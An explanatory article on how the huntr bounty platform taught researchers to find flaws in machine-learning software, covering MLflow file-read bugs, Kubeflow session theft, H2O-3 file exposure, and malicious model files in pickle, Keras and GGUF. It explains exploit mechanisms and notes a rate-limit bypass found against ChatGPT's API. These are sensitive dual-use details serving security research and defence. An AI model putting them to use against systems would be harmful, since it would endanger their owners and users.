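# How huntr taught researchers to find security flaws in machine-learning software

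## What huntr was and what it published

huntr is a platform on which outside security researchers earn money for finding flaws in other people's software. Adam Nygate founded it in 2020, as huntr.dev, for open-source projects of any kind. In August 2023 Protect AI, a Seattle company that sells security products for artificial intelligence, bought it and narrowed it to the software with which people build and run machine-learning models. Over the next two years huntr and Protect AI published write-ups, guides and interviews aimed at people who already knew how to attack a website or a file parser and had never looked at a machine-learning project. Palo Alto Networks, a larger security firm, acquired huntr in July 2025, and huntr stopped taking reports on open-source projects on 30 June 2026.

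huntr paid bug bounties, which are rewards for outside researchers who send in valid reports of security flaws. Google and Microsoft run bounty programmes for their own products, and most other programmes sit on shared platforms such as HackerOne. huntr differed by paying for flaws in open-source projects. *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review…* (Ayala, Ngo and Garcia, 2025) points out that the maintainers of such projects, who must judge and fix whatever researchers report, typically have neither a security background nor adequate funding. A successful researcher might also get a CVE, an entry with a unique number in the public catalogue of known security flaws, which mattered to beginners. In *AI Threat Research*, an episode of the MLSecOps Podcast from about March 2024, Protect AI researcher Dan McInerney said that CVEs "look phenomenal" on the résumé of anyone trying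 to get into the field.

### A model, saved and loaded

An analyst who wants to predict house prices might use a library such as TensorFlow to train a model on records of past sales. Training produces a large set of numbers, called weights, in the computer's memory. The analyst saves the weights in a model file, which often also describes the model's structure. The analyst then uploads the file to a public site such as Hugging Face, or to the company's MLOps tool (software for tracking, storing, training or serving models, such as the popular MLflow). When a colleague downloads the file and loads it, the colleague's program rebuilds objects in memory from the stored data, which is called deserialization.

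An attacker can get in through the MLOps tool or through a model file when someone loads it. An MLOps tool is usually a web server that takes in and hands out files, so a request that makes it read or write the wrong file may expose models, data or passwords. Loading a model file is dangerous because some formats hold more than numbers. Pickle, a general-purpose Python format, can record function calls that Python makes while it rebuilds an object. If a stranger has tampered with the file, their instructions run on the colleague's machine during loading, before the model predicts any prices. This is called code execution, and the remedy is a format that holds only data, read by a program that checks what it reads.

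None of this takes much knowledge of machine learning, and that was huntr's pitch. On the podcast, McInerney summarized a model's life cycle in about 30 seconds and said that was basically all a newcomer had to know. The lesson was that machine learning involves a lot of file handling, so uploads and downloads are the place to look for flaws. His colleague Marcello Salvati said that "99%" of what was on huntr was traditional network services and web applications. He thought security people stayed away because they wrongly assumed they needed a "hardcore ML background".

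The 99% figure is a spoken estimate, but some data supports the general point. Ayala and Garcia (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bug Bounties for AI/ML Open-Source Vulnerabilities in GitHub Repositories*, collected 6,427 huntr reports on AI and other projects. The most common category among the AI flaws was path traversal, in which a request reaches files outside the intended folder, at 11.3%. It was followed by faulty access control, denial of service, injection of operating-system commands and stored cross-site scripting. Any web tester would recognise all five, though together they make up only about a third of the AI flaws. The programme's scope also favoured web testers, because when McInerney and Salvati spoke, huntr offered no bounties for attacks on models themselves, such as persuading a chatbot to break its rules, which would have required different skills.

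### The purchase

Protect AI announced the deal in Las Vegas on 8 August 2023, in the week of Black Hat and DEF CON, two of the best-known security conferences. It had a booth at Black Hat, and its head of threat research, Chloé Messdaghi, was scheduled to chair a panel at DEF CON's AI Village on getting started in AI bug bounty hunting. The company said there was a "critical lack of AI/ML skills and expertise" among security researchers and offered $50,000 in a first contest, which focused on Hugging Face's Transformers library. In October, Protect AI gave a talk called "AI Security: Like Hacking in the 90's" at Microsoft's BlueHat conference.

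Protect AI's own staff had already published flaws in MLflow that spring. Huntr gave the company a network of more than 10,000 researchers and the right to assign CVE numbers, and had been the world's fifth-largest issuer of those numbers in 2022. Protect AI's chief executive, Ian Swanson, told Novinson (2023) that the company had tried huntr out at the end of 2022 and liked how deeply its members examined machine-learning packages. Swanson expected most members to stay despite the change of scope, and said more than 125 machine-learning code repositories would be open to them from the start.

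huntr told its users in a migration FAQ that it would no longer handle reports for projects missing from its new list, and that it would pay bounties on reports already submitted only if they passed validation by 30 November 2023. It still accepted conventional flaws if they affected AI systems. huntr now checked whether each reported flaw let someone read or write models or training data, and if it did, the bounty could rise as much as tenfold. huntr planned to teach from the beginning, and in the same FAQ it promised a getting-started guide, followed by a set of testing tools built from the flaws that members reported.

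### What happened to a report

The deadlines in this account come from huntr's *Participation Guidelines* as of September 2025. In 2023 huntr told users that the submission process "remains the same" at its core, but it also said it planned to start by reworking triage (checking whether a report is valid, new and serious). The exact numbers of days may therefore have been set after the purchase.

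A researcher who has found a flaw in software such as an MLOps tool first demonstrates it on a copy they run themselves, because huntr rejects demonstrations against somebody else's installation. The researcher then submits a report through a form on the website, with a proof of concept, a minimal demonstration that the flaw can be exploited. huntr acknowledges the report by e-mail and keeps it private by default, visible only to the researcher, the maintainers huntr has contacted and the site's administrators. In the meantime, the researcher may not post the report elsewhere or contact the maintainer by another route. Doing so forfeits the bounty, according to an April 2024 copy of huntr's *Terms of Service*.

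huntr then invites the maintainer to judge the report. If the maintainer validates it, the researcher earns the bounty and, where one applies, a CVE. If the maintainer does not answer, huntr's own team decides within 45 days. (huntr gave the same 45 days, "as usual", in huntr's *New top bounty*, the page for its later model-file programme.) A maintainer who thinks a flaw too slight for a CVE will generally get their way, but huntr reserves the right to overrule them when many users are at risk.

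huntr then encourages maintainers to write the patch, though the researcher may submit one. Whoever supplies the accepted fix can earn an extra payment, usually 25% of the original bounty. huntr pays once a month, typically on the 25th, but its terms allow it up to two months from validation to pay. Ninety days after the researcher creates the report, the report and any CVE automatically join the queue for publication, though maintainers can ask for a reasonable extension.

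Reviews were slower than the 45-day rule suggests. Ayala and Garcia put the average review time for AI reports at 85.7 days, with 81.5% of reviews taking one to three months. They do not say which event marks the end of a review, so some of the difference from 45 days may reflect the 90-day publication date.

Ayala and Garcia found that 49.5% of the AI flaws with a severity rating remained unfixed after disclosure, compared with 0.3% for other projects. McInerney, by contrast, had told podcast listeners that "pretty much all of them get fixed". Ayala and Garcia take the difference between AI and other projects as a sign that AI flaws are harder to patch. A change of policy may account for part of it. In the 2023 FAQ, huntr said that it wanted to be able to go public when a maintainer was uncooperative or silent, and reports published this way would tend to enter the data unfixed.

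### What Protect AI sold

Protect AI sold early access to huntr's findings. Swanson told Novinson that huntr's feed would go into AI Radar, Protect AI's monitoring product, and that customers would learn of flaws weeks before the public did. In May 2024 Protect AI launched Sightline, a database built on huntr's findings. The community was by then adding more than 50 flaws a month. Anyone could browse the published entries for free, and enterprise customers could also see undisclosed ones, on average 30 days before they reached the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue.

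huntr's terms left room for this. Researchers assigned to huntr the exclusive rights in their reports, including the right to pass them to any party for any purpose, and promised to disclose nothing until huntr had published. They kept the right to use their own findings for non-commercial research and education. It is an awkward fit with the guidelines, under which a private report is visible only to the reporter, the maintainers and the administrators, although Protect AI did not specify how much of a report its customers saw.

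So the guides and interviews recruited suppliers for a product, and the company that published them gained from a large and neglected threat. That is a reason for caution about claims of scale and need, such as Swanson's remark that there was "nothing else like this" and that the world desperately needed it. It is little reason to doubt an explanation of how a particular flaw works, because anyone can check that against the code.

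### The material

*Accounts of a discovered flaw* each explain how one bug works. In *MXNet Unsafe Pointer Usage*, guest author Haex describes a commonly used function in MXNet, a library for creating models, that mishandles memory in a way that lets an attacker execute code. The attacker can do this remotely if, for example, a web application passes its users' input to MXNet. Other accounts cover the machine-learning tools Kubeflow and H2O-3, as well as ChatGPT.

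*Guides to file formats* explain how a model file can harm the program that reads it. huntr's *GGUF File Format Vulnerabilities* covers a format that people use to distribute models such as Llama-2. A researcher known as retr0reg found that the loading code read the number of entries from the file and reserved memory for them without checking the number. A very large value makes the calculation wrap round to a small one, as an odometer does after its highest reading, so the program reserves too little memory and writes past the end of it. The fix is to check every count and length before using it. The guide also recounts retr0reg's discovery, so the two genres overlap, and it closes with an advertisement for bounties at up to double the previous rate.

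*Tutorials on tools and method* teach working habits. Salvati's *Getting Started with Docker* introduces a program that runs other software in an isolated container, a convenient way to set up the private copy that huntr's rules require. McInerney wrote a beginner's guide to web application security. On the podcast, his first advice was to read the valid reports on huntr's public Hacktivity page, because they show which attacks work in the real world. He said newcomers who start with general reference works get lost in hundreds of variants.

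huntr published *interviews with researchers* to encourage readers. Its *Spotlight on zpbrent* profiles a member who earned $1,500 for finding CVE-2023-6730, a flaw rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity. The profile ends by telling readers they could be next and pointing them to the beginner's guide.

Protect AI's staff wrote much of the instruction, and outside researchers contributed findings, guest posts and their own stories. McInerney and Salvati, who wrote tutorials, also triaged incoming reports, so their readers were learning from the people who would review their first submissions. The earliest pieces appeared on Protect AI's blog, and the later guides and the interviews appeared on huntr's. Huntr's staff also appeared on the MLSecOps Podcast, which belonged to a practitioner community that Protect AI ran.

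huntr's blog posts are hard to date because the site lists them without dates and somebody has edited the older ones. The words "(acquired by Palo Alto Networks)" follow Protect AI's name in Salvati's tutorial, in the note above Haex's article and in the sentence about zpbrent's bounty. The phrase was probably added later in all three, since the purchase came in July 2025, long after the events in at least the last of them. Protect AI's own site still shows dates. Its *Posts by Dan McInerney* dates the two MLflow articles to 6 March and 5 June 2023, and the first of them, *Hacking AI* (2023), still shows its date under a banner announcing the Palo Alto Networks deal. For write-ups that first appeared on Protect AI's site, the original page is therefore the more reliable source.

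The rest can be dated only from clues in the text. McInerney mentions on the podcast that the Claude 3 Opus model "just came out", which points to March 2024. The zpbrent interview opens by describing a community of over 15,000. Protect AI had claimed 10,000 members in August 2023, SiliconANGLE (2024) reported 13,000 in January 2024, and Protect AI gave the figure as 15,000 in its Sightline announcement that May. The interview therefore probably dates from the spring of 2024 or later, unless whoever added Palo Alto Networks to the text also updated the number.

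## 2023: write-ups on flaws in machine-learning servers

In 2023 Protect AI published a series of write-ups, most titled "Hacking AI" or "Hacking AI/ML", on flaws in machine-learning software. The write-ups mostly covered ordinary web flaws. Several of these were serious mainly because the server gave far too much access to anyone who could connect to it, so an attacker needed only a small mistake by the developers, or none.

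### Fetching files from MLflow

The post of 6 March 2023 describes MLflow working as designed. MLflow had no login by default and no built-in way to add one. Anyone who could open its web page could download a trained model, along with the training data if the company stored it there. Protect AI warned that a firewall was not enough, since one successful phishing e-mail puts an attacker inside the network. Dan McInerney told Constantin, in *Critical flaw in AI testing framework MLflow*, that the safest arrangement was to keep MLflow on a closed-off part of the internal network, behind a separate server that required a password. Even then, each user could download everyone else's models. Almost none of the MLflow servers exposed to the internet had such a password.

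On 23 March Protect AI made public CVE-2023-1177, a flaw in MLflow that scored 10 out of 10 for severity. It is a local file inclusion, which lets an attacker read private files on the server's disk. To find it, Protect AI's researchers installed MLflow, placed a proxy between browser and server to read every request, and clicked through the interface. When they registered a model, the browser sent the location of the model's folder, which the web page did not show. They could change that location to anywhere else on the server, but at first this did not seem useful.

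The researchers then noticed a server error in the proxy's log. It came from an undocumented MLflow request that fetched a named file from a registered model's folder. The documented download request had a guard to stop users from navigating out of the permitted folder, and the researchers had already failed to get past it. The undocumented request lacked that guard, and it let an attacker choose the starting folder, so they didn't need to navigate out of a permitted one.

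An attacker without an account could therefore read any file that the person who started MLflow could read. The most valuable were private keys for logging in to the machine and credentials for cloud services, because the attacker could use those to run code. Protect AI found that seven in ten of the exposed servers stored their files with Amazon's cloud service, so many of them probably held credentials for it.

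The maintainers fixed the flaw within weeks, in version 2.2.1. On 27 March, four days after publication, a huntr user reported a way round the fix. The patch detected a path that ran straight from the top of the disk to a forbidden folder, but missed the same path with a dot added. A dot means "the current folder", so adding one doesn't change where the path leads. Another researcher privately reported a second bypass on 20 April. Protect AI worked out from the resulting patch that MLflow had still accepted steps up the folder tree at the end of a remote storage address. This exposed files on the storage server rather than on MLflow's own machine. By June, Protect AI had confirmed that version 2.2.3 blocked the known attacks.

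Both bypasses worked because MLflow searched the text of a path for forbidden patterns, and the path to a folder can be written in many ways. A more reliable check works out where the path leads, then tests whether that location is inside the permitted folder. The episode shows that a recent patch is a good place for bug hunters to look for more flaws. Protect AI said its first report had drawn "other curious minds" to the same part of the code.

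MLflow had a similar problem in 2026 with webhooks, web addresses to which a program sends automatic notifications. MITRE's *Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF) in mlflow/mlflow* (2026) describes how MLflow accepted any webhook address without checking it. This allowed server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests on their behalf, often to internal machines the attacker cannot reach directly. huntr assigned the CVE number, and version 3.9.0 fixed the flaw, probably by adding the check that later failed.

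According to MITRE's *MLflow* (2026), the entry for CVE-2026-64849, MLflow checked the first address but not any address it was redirected to. It also looked up the server's name again after the check, when the answer might have changed. The attacker needed no login and could read the reply. MITRE published the entry on 17 August 2026, and two days later the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of actively exploited flaws. *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* (Arghire, 2026) reported that hackers were using it to steal credentials and secrets. The fix, in version 3.15.0, came more than three years after the first bypass showed how easily a check can miss an input's real destination.

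### From a file path to a stolen session

Kubeflow runs machine-learning work across a cluster of computers. Protect AI's researchers went through its pages with MLflow in mind and noticed another download request containing what looked like a file path. huntr's *Account Hijacking and Internal Network Attacks in Kubeflow* describes how they tested it. Unlike MLflow, Kubeflow had some access control, through a proxy called Istio, and the researchers did not get it to return arbitrary files. They then sent unexpected values in the request's fields and found that text from three of those fields could run as a script in the returned page.

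This is cross-site scripting, in which a website includes an attacker's text in a page and the visitor's browser runs it as part of the site. If a logged-in Kubeflow user clicked a link the attacker had prepared, the script could read the user's session cookie, which the site uses to recognise someone who has already logged in. The attacker could then use the cookie to take over the account. Because Kubeflow lets users open a terminal and run programs, the attacker could also run code from the stolen account. The usual fixes are to convert special characters so that browsers display the text without running it, and to mark the cookie as unreadable to scripts.

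The same request also allowed server-side request forgery in two ways. By putting a web address in one field, an attacker could make Kubeflow send the user's cookie and details of the internal network to the attacker's server. Another field let a logged-in user send requests to any machine that Kubeflow could reach. These requests carried no cookies, but the replies were enough to map the network. The user received a web page if a server was running, an error if the server required a login, and nothing if no web server was listening. Developers can prevent this by allowing requests only to a fixed list of destinations.

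huntr told readers that this part of Kubeflow probably held more flaws, and it did. In August and September 2025 two professional auditors examined six Kubeflow projects. Korczynski and Korczynski (2025), in *Kubeflow Security Audit*, report 14 issues, including server-side request forgery in Kubeflow Pipelines, the component that huntr had singled out. They also found path traversal and a piece of code that was supposed to authenticate users but did not.

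A closer match to the 2023 post appeared in August 2026. OSV's *Kubeflow Pipelines* (2026) describes a web front end that passed requests to internal services and returned the replies, even when the administrator had switched authorization on. This was worse than the 2023 flaw, which required a login and allowed only simple requests to fetch data. The newer flaw required no account and also let an attacker send data, possibly changing what the internal services stored. Version 2.17.0 fixed the newer flaw.

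CVE-2026-47237, published in July 2026, had the same result as the cookie theft but a different cause. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-47237* (2026), a contributor to just one Kubeflow workspace could steal other users' authorization tokens and take over their accounts. Ordinary users already had the contributor role where Kubeflow created workspaces automatically. Insinuator's *CVE-2026-47237* attributes the flaw to excessive permissions over Istio, the proxy that huntr had described in 2023 as an added layer of protection. Kubeflow fixed the flaw by removing those permissions.

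Criminals had broken into Kubeflow earlier with much less effort. Microsoft's *Misconfigured Kubeflow workloads are a security risk* describes a campaign that installed cryptocurrency miners on tens of clusters, most of which ran Kubeflow. By default, only people inside the cluster's network could reach Kubeflow's dashboard. Microsoft believed that some users had opened it to the internet for convenience, which let anyone start programs on the cluster. Machine-learning clusters tend to have powerful hardware, which suited the attackers.

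### Insecure by design

H2O-3 is a tool for building models with little programming. In huntr's *H2O Exposes Entire Filesystem*, Protect AI's researchers reported that anyone who could connect to an H2O-3 server could list its files and read or overwrite any of them.

MLflow's flaw was a coding error, because the developers had written a check but did not apply it to one request. H2O-3's flaw was in its design, which let anyone who connected use its features for listing, reading and saving files. Fixing that kind of problem takes more than patching a single check. The developers have to decide who may use each feature and which folders it may access, and then build those restrictions.

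The researchers concluded that H2O-3 was not meant only for use on one's own computer, where its user can read the files anyway. It offered several ways to log in, which implied a server with many users, and they found no warning in the documentation. A person who followed the quick-start guide and ran the standalone program exposed their files to the whole network, even after setting it to use only the local address. The one safe method the researchers identified was to start H2O-3 from a programming language and leave its local-only setting unchanged. They contacted the maintainers several times over several months and got no reply. When huntr published the post, the current version had no fix.

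The overwriting feature saved data as a table, so an attacker could ruin a file but could not easily plant a working login key or script. huntr asked readers to check whether any of H2O-3's many other saving functions would write raw data. A researcher later reported a flaw that allowed this, CVE-2024-5986, through huntr. GitLab's *CVE-2024-5986* (2026) explains that an attacker could get H2O-3 to accept chosen text as the header of an empty file, then export the result over any file on the server. The flaw scored 9.1 out of 10 for severity, and in May 2026 GitLab still listed no fix.

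The post was less reliable about attacks using models that H2O-3 had saved as plain Java objects. The researchers had shown that such a model could carry hidden commands while still making normal predictions, but they said nobody could upload one to the server. However, OpenCVE's *CVE-2023-6016* (2023) records code execution on H2O servers through the feature for importing these models. Huntr assigned the CVE number that November. OpenCVE lists no fix, whereas Checkmarx's *Improper Control of Generation of Code ('Code Injection')* limits the flaw to versions before 3.46.0.1.

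The file listing eventually got a CVE, although it had been called a design choice. NIST's *CVE-2024-5550*, published in June 2024 from a huntr report, describes it as an exposure of sensitive information.

Protect AI judged fairly well where further flaws would turn up, but this does not prove that the people who found them had learned from the posts. The catalogue entries do not record why anyone looked where they did, the Kubeflow auditors were commissioned to examine the code, and an experienced web tester would try file paths without prompting.

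### Memory addresses and odd replies

Sierra Haex's guest post on MXNet is about pointers, which are memory addresses. Many MXNet functions give these addresses to the program using the library and later accept them back without checks. Haex picked a function that reads a small value from one address and writes it to another, so someone who controls both addresses can copy data around the program's memory a few bytes at a time. She used this to redirect one of Python's built-in functions to her own instructions.

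A local attacker gains little, because someone who can call MXNet with arbitrary addresses can usually run code on the machine already. To demonstrate a remote attack, Haex had to write a vulnerable web application that passed memory addresses from visitors straight to MXNet and showed visitors where objects were in memory. A normal application takes pictures or numbers from its users and has no reason to do either. Protect AI's warning about remote attacks through web applications therefore implied a broader danger than the demonstration supports. It would still be sensible for MXNet to keep the addresses in an internal table and give callers a token for each object, as Haex proposed.

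huntr's *Advanced API Attacks in ChatGPT* is mostly about method. The researchers ran an automated scan of ChatGPT's programming interface, not expecting it to find a flaw, and watched the status code and length of each reply. Nearly all the replies had the same code and were 864 bytes long, but one differed in both and contained two responses to a single request. The researchers removed one piece of that request at a time and worked out that the front-end server was splitting it into several requests. They used this to get 31 valid answers in 50 seconds from a model limited to 20 requests a minute. OpenAI decided that this was not a vulnerability, so the post is more useful as an example of investigating unusual replies than as evidence of a flaw in ChatGPT.

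### Releasing the tools

Protect AI released free programs with several of the write-ups. DLflow downloaded everything stored on an open MLflow server. A scanner tested whether a server had CVE-2023-1177, and MLFIflow exploited the flaw to search for login keys and cloud credentials. Kubejack produced cookie-stealing links for Kubeflow and sent requests through Kubeflow into the internal network.

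The scanner is the easiest to defend because common network scanners did not recognise MLflow, so a security team might not know that its colleagues were running it. Protect AI made this point in *AIØD*, an announcement that also advertised the company's products. Constantin noticed that the release notes for the repaired version mentioned no security fix, so even a careful administrator could have missed the urgency. The maintainers had issued the patch before Protect AI published the details.

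MLFIflow is harder to justify, because a company can decide to update without first collecting its own secret keys. Hired testers may need a full demonstration to persuade a reluctant manager, but a thief could download the same program and had more than 800 public servers to try it on. Fixes were available by the time Protect AI added the two bypasses to its tools, but the number of public servers had risen from 867 to over 1,000, and some owners had presumably not updated. It is less clear whether a fix existed when Kubejack was released, because huntr listed Kubeflow 1.7.0 and earlier as affected without naming a fixed version.

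H2O-3 had no patch. The maintainers' silence was a reason to publish, since users had no other warning and could protect themselves at once by keeping the server off the network. Withholding the write-up would have hidden little, because anyone who tried the software could find the dangerous features. Asking readers to find something worse was more questionable, because huntr could keep a new report private for a time but had no reason to expect a prompt fix from maintainers who had ignored it for months.

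There is little evidence on whether criminals used Protect AI's tools. According to OpenCVE, CVE-2023-6016 is not on CISA's list of exploited flaws, but a flaw can be missing because nobody has confirmed an attack. By August 2026, attackers clearly wanted what MLFIflow had been built to find. Besides the MLflow thefts, *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) described attackers harvesting credentials and mining cryptocurrency on exposed AI systems.

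## 2024 to 2025: guides to attacks through model files

An attacker has to reach an MLflow or Kubeflow server over a network to attack it, but a malicious model file gets past the firewall because the victim downloads it. Protect AI had already encountered a similar problem in H2O-3, whose saved models could carry hidden commands. Huntr later set up a separate bounty programme for model-file vulnerabilities (MFVs), which are flaws that a crafted model file triggers when someone loads or uses it.

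The huntr guide *How to Hunt Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning Model File Formats* argued for the programme on the grounds that most researchers were busy with web flaws. It said the programs that read model files had the same kinds of bug as other file parsers but had not been "picked clean by decades of security research". Protect AI also had a business reason to want such files, because it scanned models for Hugging Face.

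huntr's *Submit a Model Format vulnerability* covered every format. A flaw could earn up to $3,000, or $1,500 if it involved pickle, probably because everyone in the field already knew that pickle files could run code. huntr accepted flaws in how programs load files, as well as backdoors, which are harmful behaviours deliberately hidden in a model. It set each reward case by case and called the programme a beta, so it could not promise a CVE or a publication date.

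### How a model file does harm

Pickle files can record function calls because some objects need setting up when Python rebuilds them. huntr's *Don't Trust Your Model* explains that an attacker can choose the function to be called, such as one that runs operating-system commands. PyTorch, one of the most popular machine-learning libraries, saves its models with pickle. To guard against such attacks, it has a restricted reader that accepts numbers and a few basic types and refuses to import anything else. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) points out that the user must then get the model's structure separately, as code that may also come from a stranger.

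Keras, a library for building neural networks, assembles a model from layers that each do one calculation. A Lambda layer lets the user write their own calculation in Python. Keras saves this calculation in the model file as bytecode, the compact form of a program that Python runs, so an attacker can put any program in the file. Keras 2.13 introduced safe mode, which is on by default and stops Keras from loading this code.

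huntr's *Hunting Vulnerabilities in Keras Model Deserialization* describes the Lambda flaw but gets one step wrong. According to the guide, code can run during unmarshalling, when Python turns the stored bytes back into bytecode. The Keras source code that the security company Corgea reproduced shows otherwise. Unmarshalling produces a code object, Keras wraps the object in a function, and nothing runs until something calls the function. Keras may make that call while it is still loading the model, so the victim is no better off. A bug hunter does need to know the difference, because finding a way to get a function called was the hard part of the next big Keras flaw.

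ONNX is a format for moving models between tools. It describes a model as a network of standard operations, and developers can add custom operators written in native code, which runs directly on the processor. huntr advised readers to treat an ONNX model with custom operators like native code. This is sensible if the operators' code comes with the model, but the model file refers to them only by name. The victim's program must already have a library that implements them, so an attacker has to get the victim to install a malicious library or find a bug in one the victim already uses. Digregorio and colleagues considered arbitrary code execution through ONNX unlikely for much the same reason.

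GGUF files contain no programs, but a malicious one can exploit a memory flaw in the software that loads it. Suppose, to keep the numbers small, that a loader stores sizes in 8 bits, so the largest size it can hold is 255. A file declares six records of 48 bytes each. They need 288 bytes, but the count restarts from zero after 255, so the loader calculates 288 − 256 = 32. It reserves 32 bytes and then copies in all six records. The last 256 bytes overwrite whatever comes next in memory, and an attacker who chooses those bytes well may be able to take control of the program. To prevent this, the loader can divide 255 by 48 before it multiplies, and reject any file that declares more than five records.

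The real loader also used 48-byte records, but with 64-bit sizes, so the false count had to be enormous. An attacker can easily supply one, because the count is just a number written in the file. Archibald's *GGML GGUF File Format Vulnerabilities* describes a demonstration in which the loader reserved 224 bytes and then wrote 1,280 records. He found similar mistakes in the code for reading text, arrays and the model's weights.

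huntr credited retr0reg with discovering these flaws, but Archibald had reported them to the developers on 23 January 2024, and the patches were in place by 29 January. Talos (2024), Cisco's security research group, published one of them that February. retr0reg may well have found them independently. huntr's guide gives no date for the discovery and does not mention the others.

The guide's advice to look for unchecked numbers held up better. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) records another size calculation that overflowed in the GGUF loader. Mondoo describes a third version of the flaw, CVE-2026-27940, which was possible because the developers had fixed the 2025 flaw in some places but not others.

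Other model files are ZIP or tar archives, which store a path for each file they contain. If a program extracts an archive without checking these paths, an attacker can use one that leads outside the intended folder, and the program will write the file there. The archive can also contain a link that looks like an ordinary folder but leads elsewhere, so that files extracted into it are written to the other location. Either way, the attacker can overwrite settings or plant a program. The fix, similar to the one for MLflow, is to work out where each file will end up, after following any links, before writing it.

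By the time huntr published *Pivoting Archive Slip Bugs into High-Value AI/ML Bounties*, it considered archive slip bugs "basically dead for bounty purposes" unless a researcher used them as a step towards something worse. It also rewarded files that its scanners missed. The post wrongly lists GGUF among the formats that are actually archives. huntr's own GGUF guide and Palo Alto Networks' knowledge base both call it a binary format. A beginner who relied on the list would look for an unpacking step that GGUF does not have.

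### What counts as a flaw

Peng Zhou, the Shanghai University professor whom huntr profiled as zpbrent, examined 33 libraries that work with Hugging Face. In *How to Make Hugging Face to Hug Worms*, Zhou (2024) counted 58 unsafe uses of pickle. An attacker could exploit six of them against people who followed Hugging Face's official instructions.

His best-known attack used a model called RagRetriever in Hugging Face's Transformers library. One repository held a settings file that contained no code but pointed to a malicious pickle file in a second repository. When a user loaded the model from the first repository with the standard function, the library downloaded the pickle and ran the attacker's code. Hugging Face scanned pickle files and displayed warnings about suspicious ones, but the user had no reason to visit the page with the warning. The settings file and the loading function each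 looked harmless on their own. Zhou also showed that the malicious code could copy itself into the victim's Hugging Face account and spread from there.

Zhou's first report was marked "informative", meaning that it described nothing serious enough to count as a vulnerability. According to huntr's *Navigating AI/ML Bug Bounty Hunting*, many machine-learning libraries took this view of pickle files on the user's own disk. The usual argument is that people who load a pickle have chosen to trust it. Zhou refined the attack to show that the victim could load a stranger's pickle without choosing to or even knowing. This persuaded the reviewers, and he received two CVEs. Protect AI's *RCE and Worm Infection via Deserialization in RagRetriever Model Loading* (2023) lists the RagRetriever flaw as fixed in Transformers 4.36.

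retr0reg had less luck with llamafile, a format that packs a language model and the program needed to run it into one executable file. huntr's *A Technical Deep Dive* explains how retr0reg inserted commands into parts of the file that stay the same from one model to the next. The altered file still worked normally, and the commands ran when it started. huntr contacted Mozilla, and llamafile's lead developer did not consider this a vulnerability.

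The developer was right, because someone who opens a llamafile has already agreed to run a program, and anyone able to alter the file could replace it with a different one. In Zhou's attack, by contrast, the victim thought they were loading a model from a repository with nothing suspicious in it. huntr conceded that retr0reg's discovery was not a vulnerability as such and compared it to tampering with ordinary executables. huntr also claimed that the inserted commands can get past many security checks because they sit in an "unaltered portion of the file", but retr0reg had altered that portion. The altered file would pass a format check because its structure was still valid, but it would fail a comparison with the publisher's checksum, a short value calculated from the file's entire contents.

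### From a Keras settings file to a running command

A Keras model file is a ZIP archive that contains the model's weights, a record of basic facts such as the Keras version, and a configuration file that describes the model's structure. (huntr's guide dates this format to Keras 3.0, but Digregorio and colleagues trace it to 2.11.) The configuration file is plain text in JSON format. For each layer, it lists a Python module (a collection of ready-made code), an item in that module, and some settings. An ordinary entry might list the Keras layers module, the standard "Dense" layer, and a size of 64 units.

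Keras imports the module, looks up the item and builds a layer from the settings. An entry can contain other entries, so Keras repeats the process until it has rebuilt the whole model. Until version 3.9, it would import any module on the victim's machine. Python comes with modules that can start other programs, and in CVE-2025-1550 an attacker could name one of those where Keras expected a layer. Safe mode didn't prevent this, because it checked for stored code and the file held only the names of functions that the victim already had.

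Mevlüt Akçam, a huntr researcher, had chosen Keras as a target for the MFV programme. *Inside CVE-2025-1550* describes how Akçam got Keras to import a dangerous function, but importing a function does not run it, and Akçam at first found no way to control its inputs. Akçam then found one in the code that rebuilds models whose layers branch and join. To reconnect the layers, Keras calls each one on the inputs listed in the configuration file. If an attacker lists a function for starting programs as a "layer", Keras calls it with the inputs the attacker chose, and the command runs while the model is still loading. Akçam added that an attacker needs only the configuration text, not the whole archive, if the victim's program will rebuild a model from that text alone.

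*Is TensorFlow Keras "Safe Mode" Actually Safe?* (2025), by the security company JFrog, describes another route, a Lambda layer that names an existing function instead of storing code. Keras always passed such a function an array of numbers as its first argument, which would make most functions fail. JFrog found one in Python's standard library that accepted the array and would then call a second function of the attacker's choice.

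Keras 3.9, released on 4 March 2025, limited imports to Keras itself and three related packages. This stopped attackers from naming Python's command-running functions directly, but the approved packages also contained powerful functions. One of them downloads a file from any web address and saves it in any folder. JFrog showed that an attacker could use it in a model to put their own login key on the victim's machine. An approved module can contain hundreds of functions written for trusted programmers, so Keras needed to restrict which items could appear in a model file, as well as where they came from.

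huntr's guide used the same download function as its main example and encouraged readers to search the approved packages for others. OSV's *GHSA-c9rc-mg46-23w3* (2025) credits JFrog with the flaw, now CVE-2025-8747, and says version 3.11.0 fixed it. huntr printed a working demonstration against version 3.10.0, apparently before that fix existed, although JFrog had already made the problem public. Another of the guide's sample programs would fail for a beginner who copied it, because it uses a name that it never defines.

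### Who found CVE-2025-1550, and which versions had it

huntr introduced Akçam's article by saying that the discovery came before Google "even filed" the CVE. Its Keras guide likewise says that huntr's researchers found the flaw and somebody else reported it independently later. MITRE's *CVE-2025-1550* (2025) credits Gabriele Digregorio, of the Politecnico di Milano. Google reserved the number on 21 February 2025 and published the entry on 11 March. The next day JFrog published its own account, to which it added a note that JFrog and Peng Zhou had each reported the issue to Keras independently.

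Akçam's article doesn't give the dates on which huntr received the report or passed it on. The CVE credit shows who reported the flaw to Google, but a huntr researcher could have found it earlier and gone without credit, because the MFV programme did not promise CVEs. huntr's claim is therefore plausible but unproven. It is clearer that several people found the same weakness at about the same time, which suggests that it was not especially hard to find once people looked.

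The sources also disagree about which versions were affected. The CVE entry lists versions from 3.0.0 up to but not including 3.8.0. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-1550* (2025), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, repeats that range, and OSV (2025) still listed 3.8.0 as the fixed version in June 2026. The Keras maintainers' advisory, reproduced in CIRCL's *GHSA-48g7-3x6r-xfhp* (2025), lists 3.9.0 as the fixed version. huntr's guide shows that the advisory is correct by printing the unrestricted import from the 3.8.0 source code. Anyone who relied on the CVE entry and upgraded only to 3.8.0 was still vulnerable.

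### Were there more?

huntr predicted that readers who explored Keras would probably find more flaws. That was a safe bet about software whose main protection had just failed, but the guide was also specific about where to look. It pointed to the approved packages and to older file formats that might lack the newer checks.

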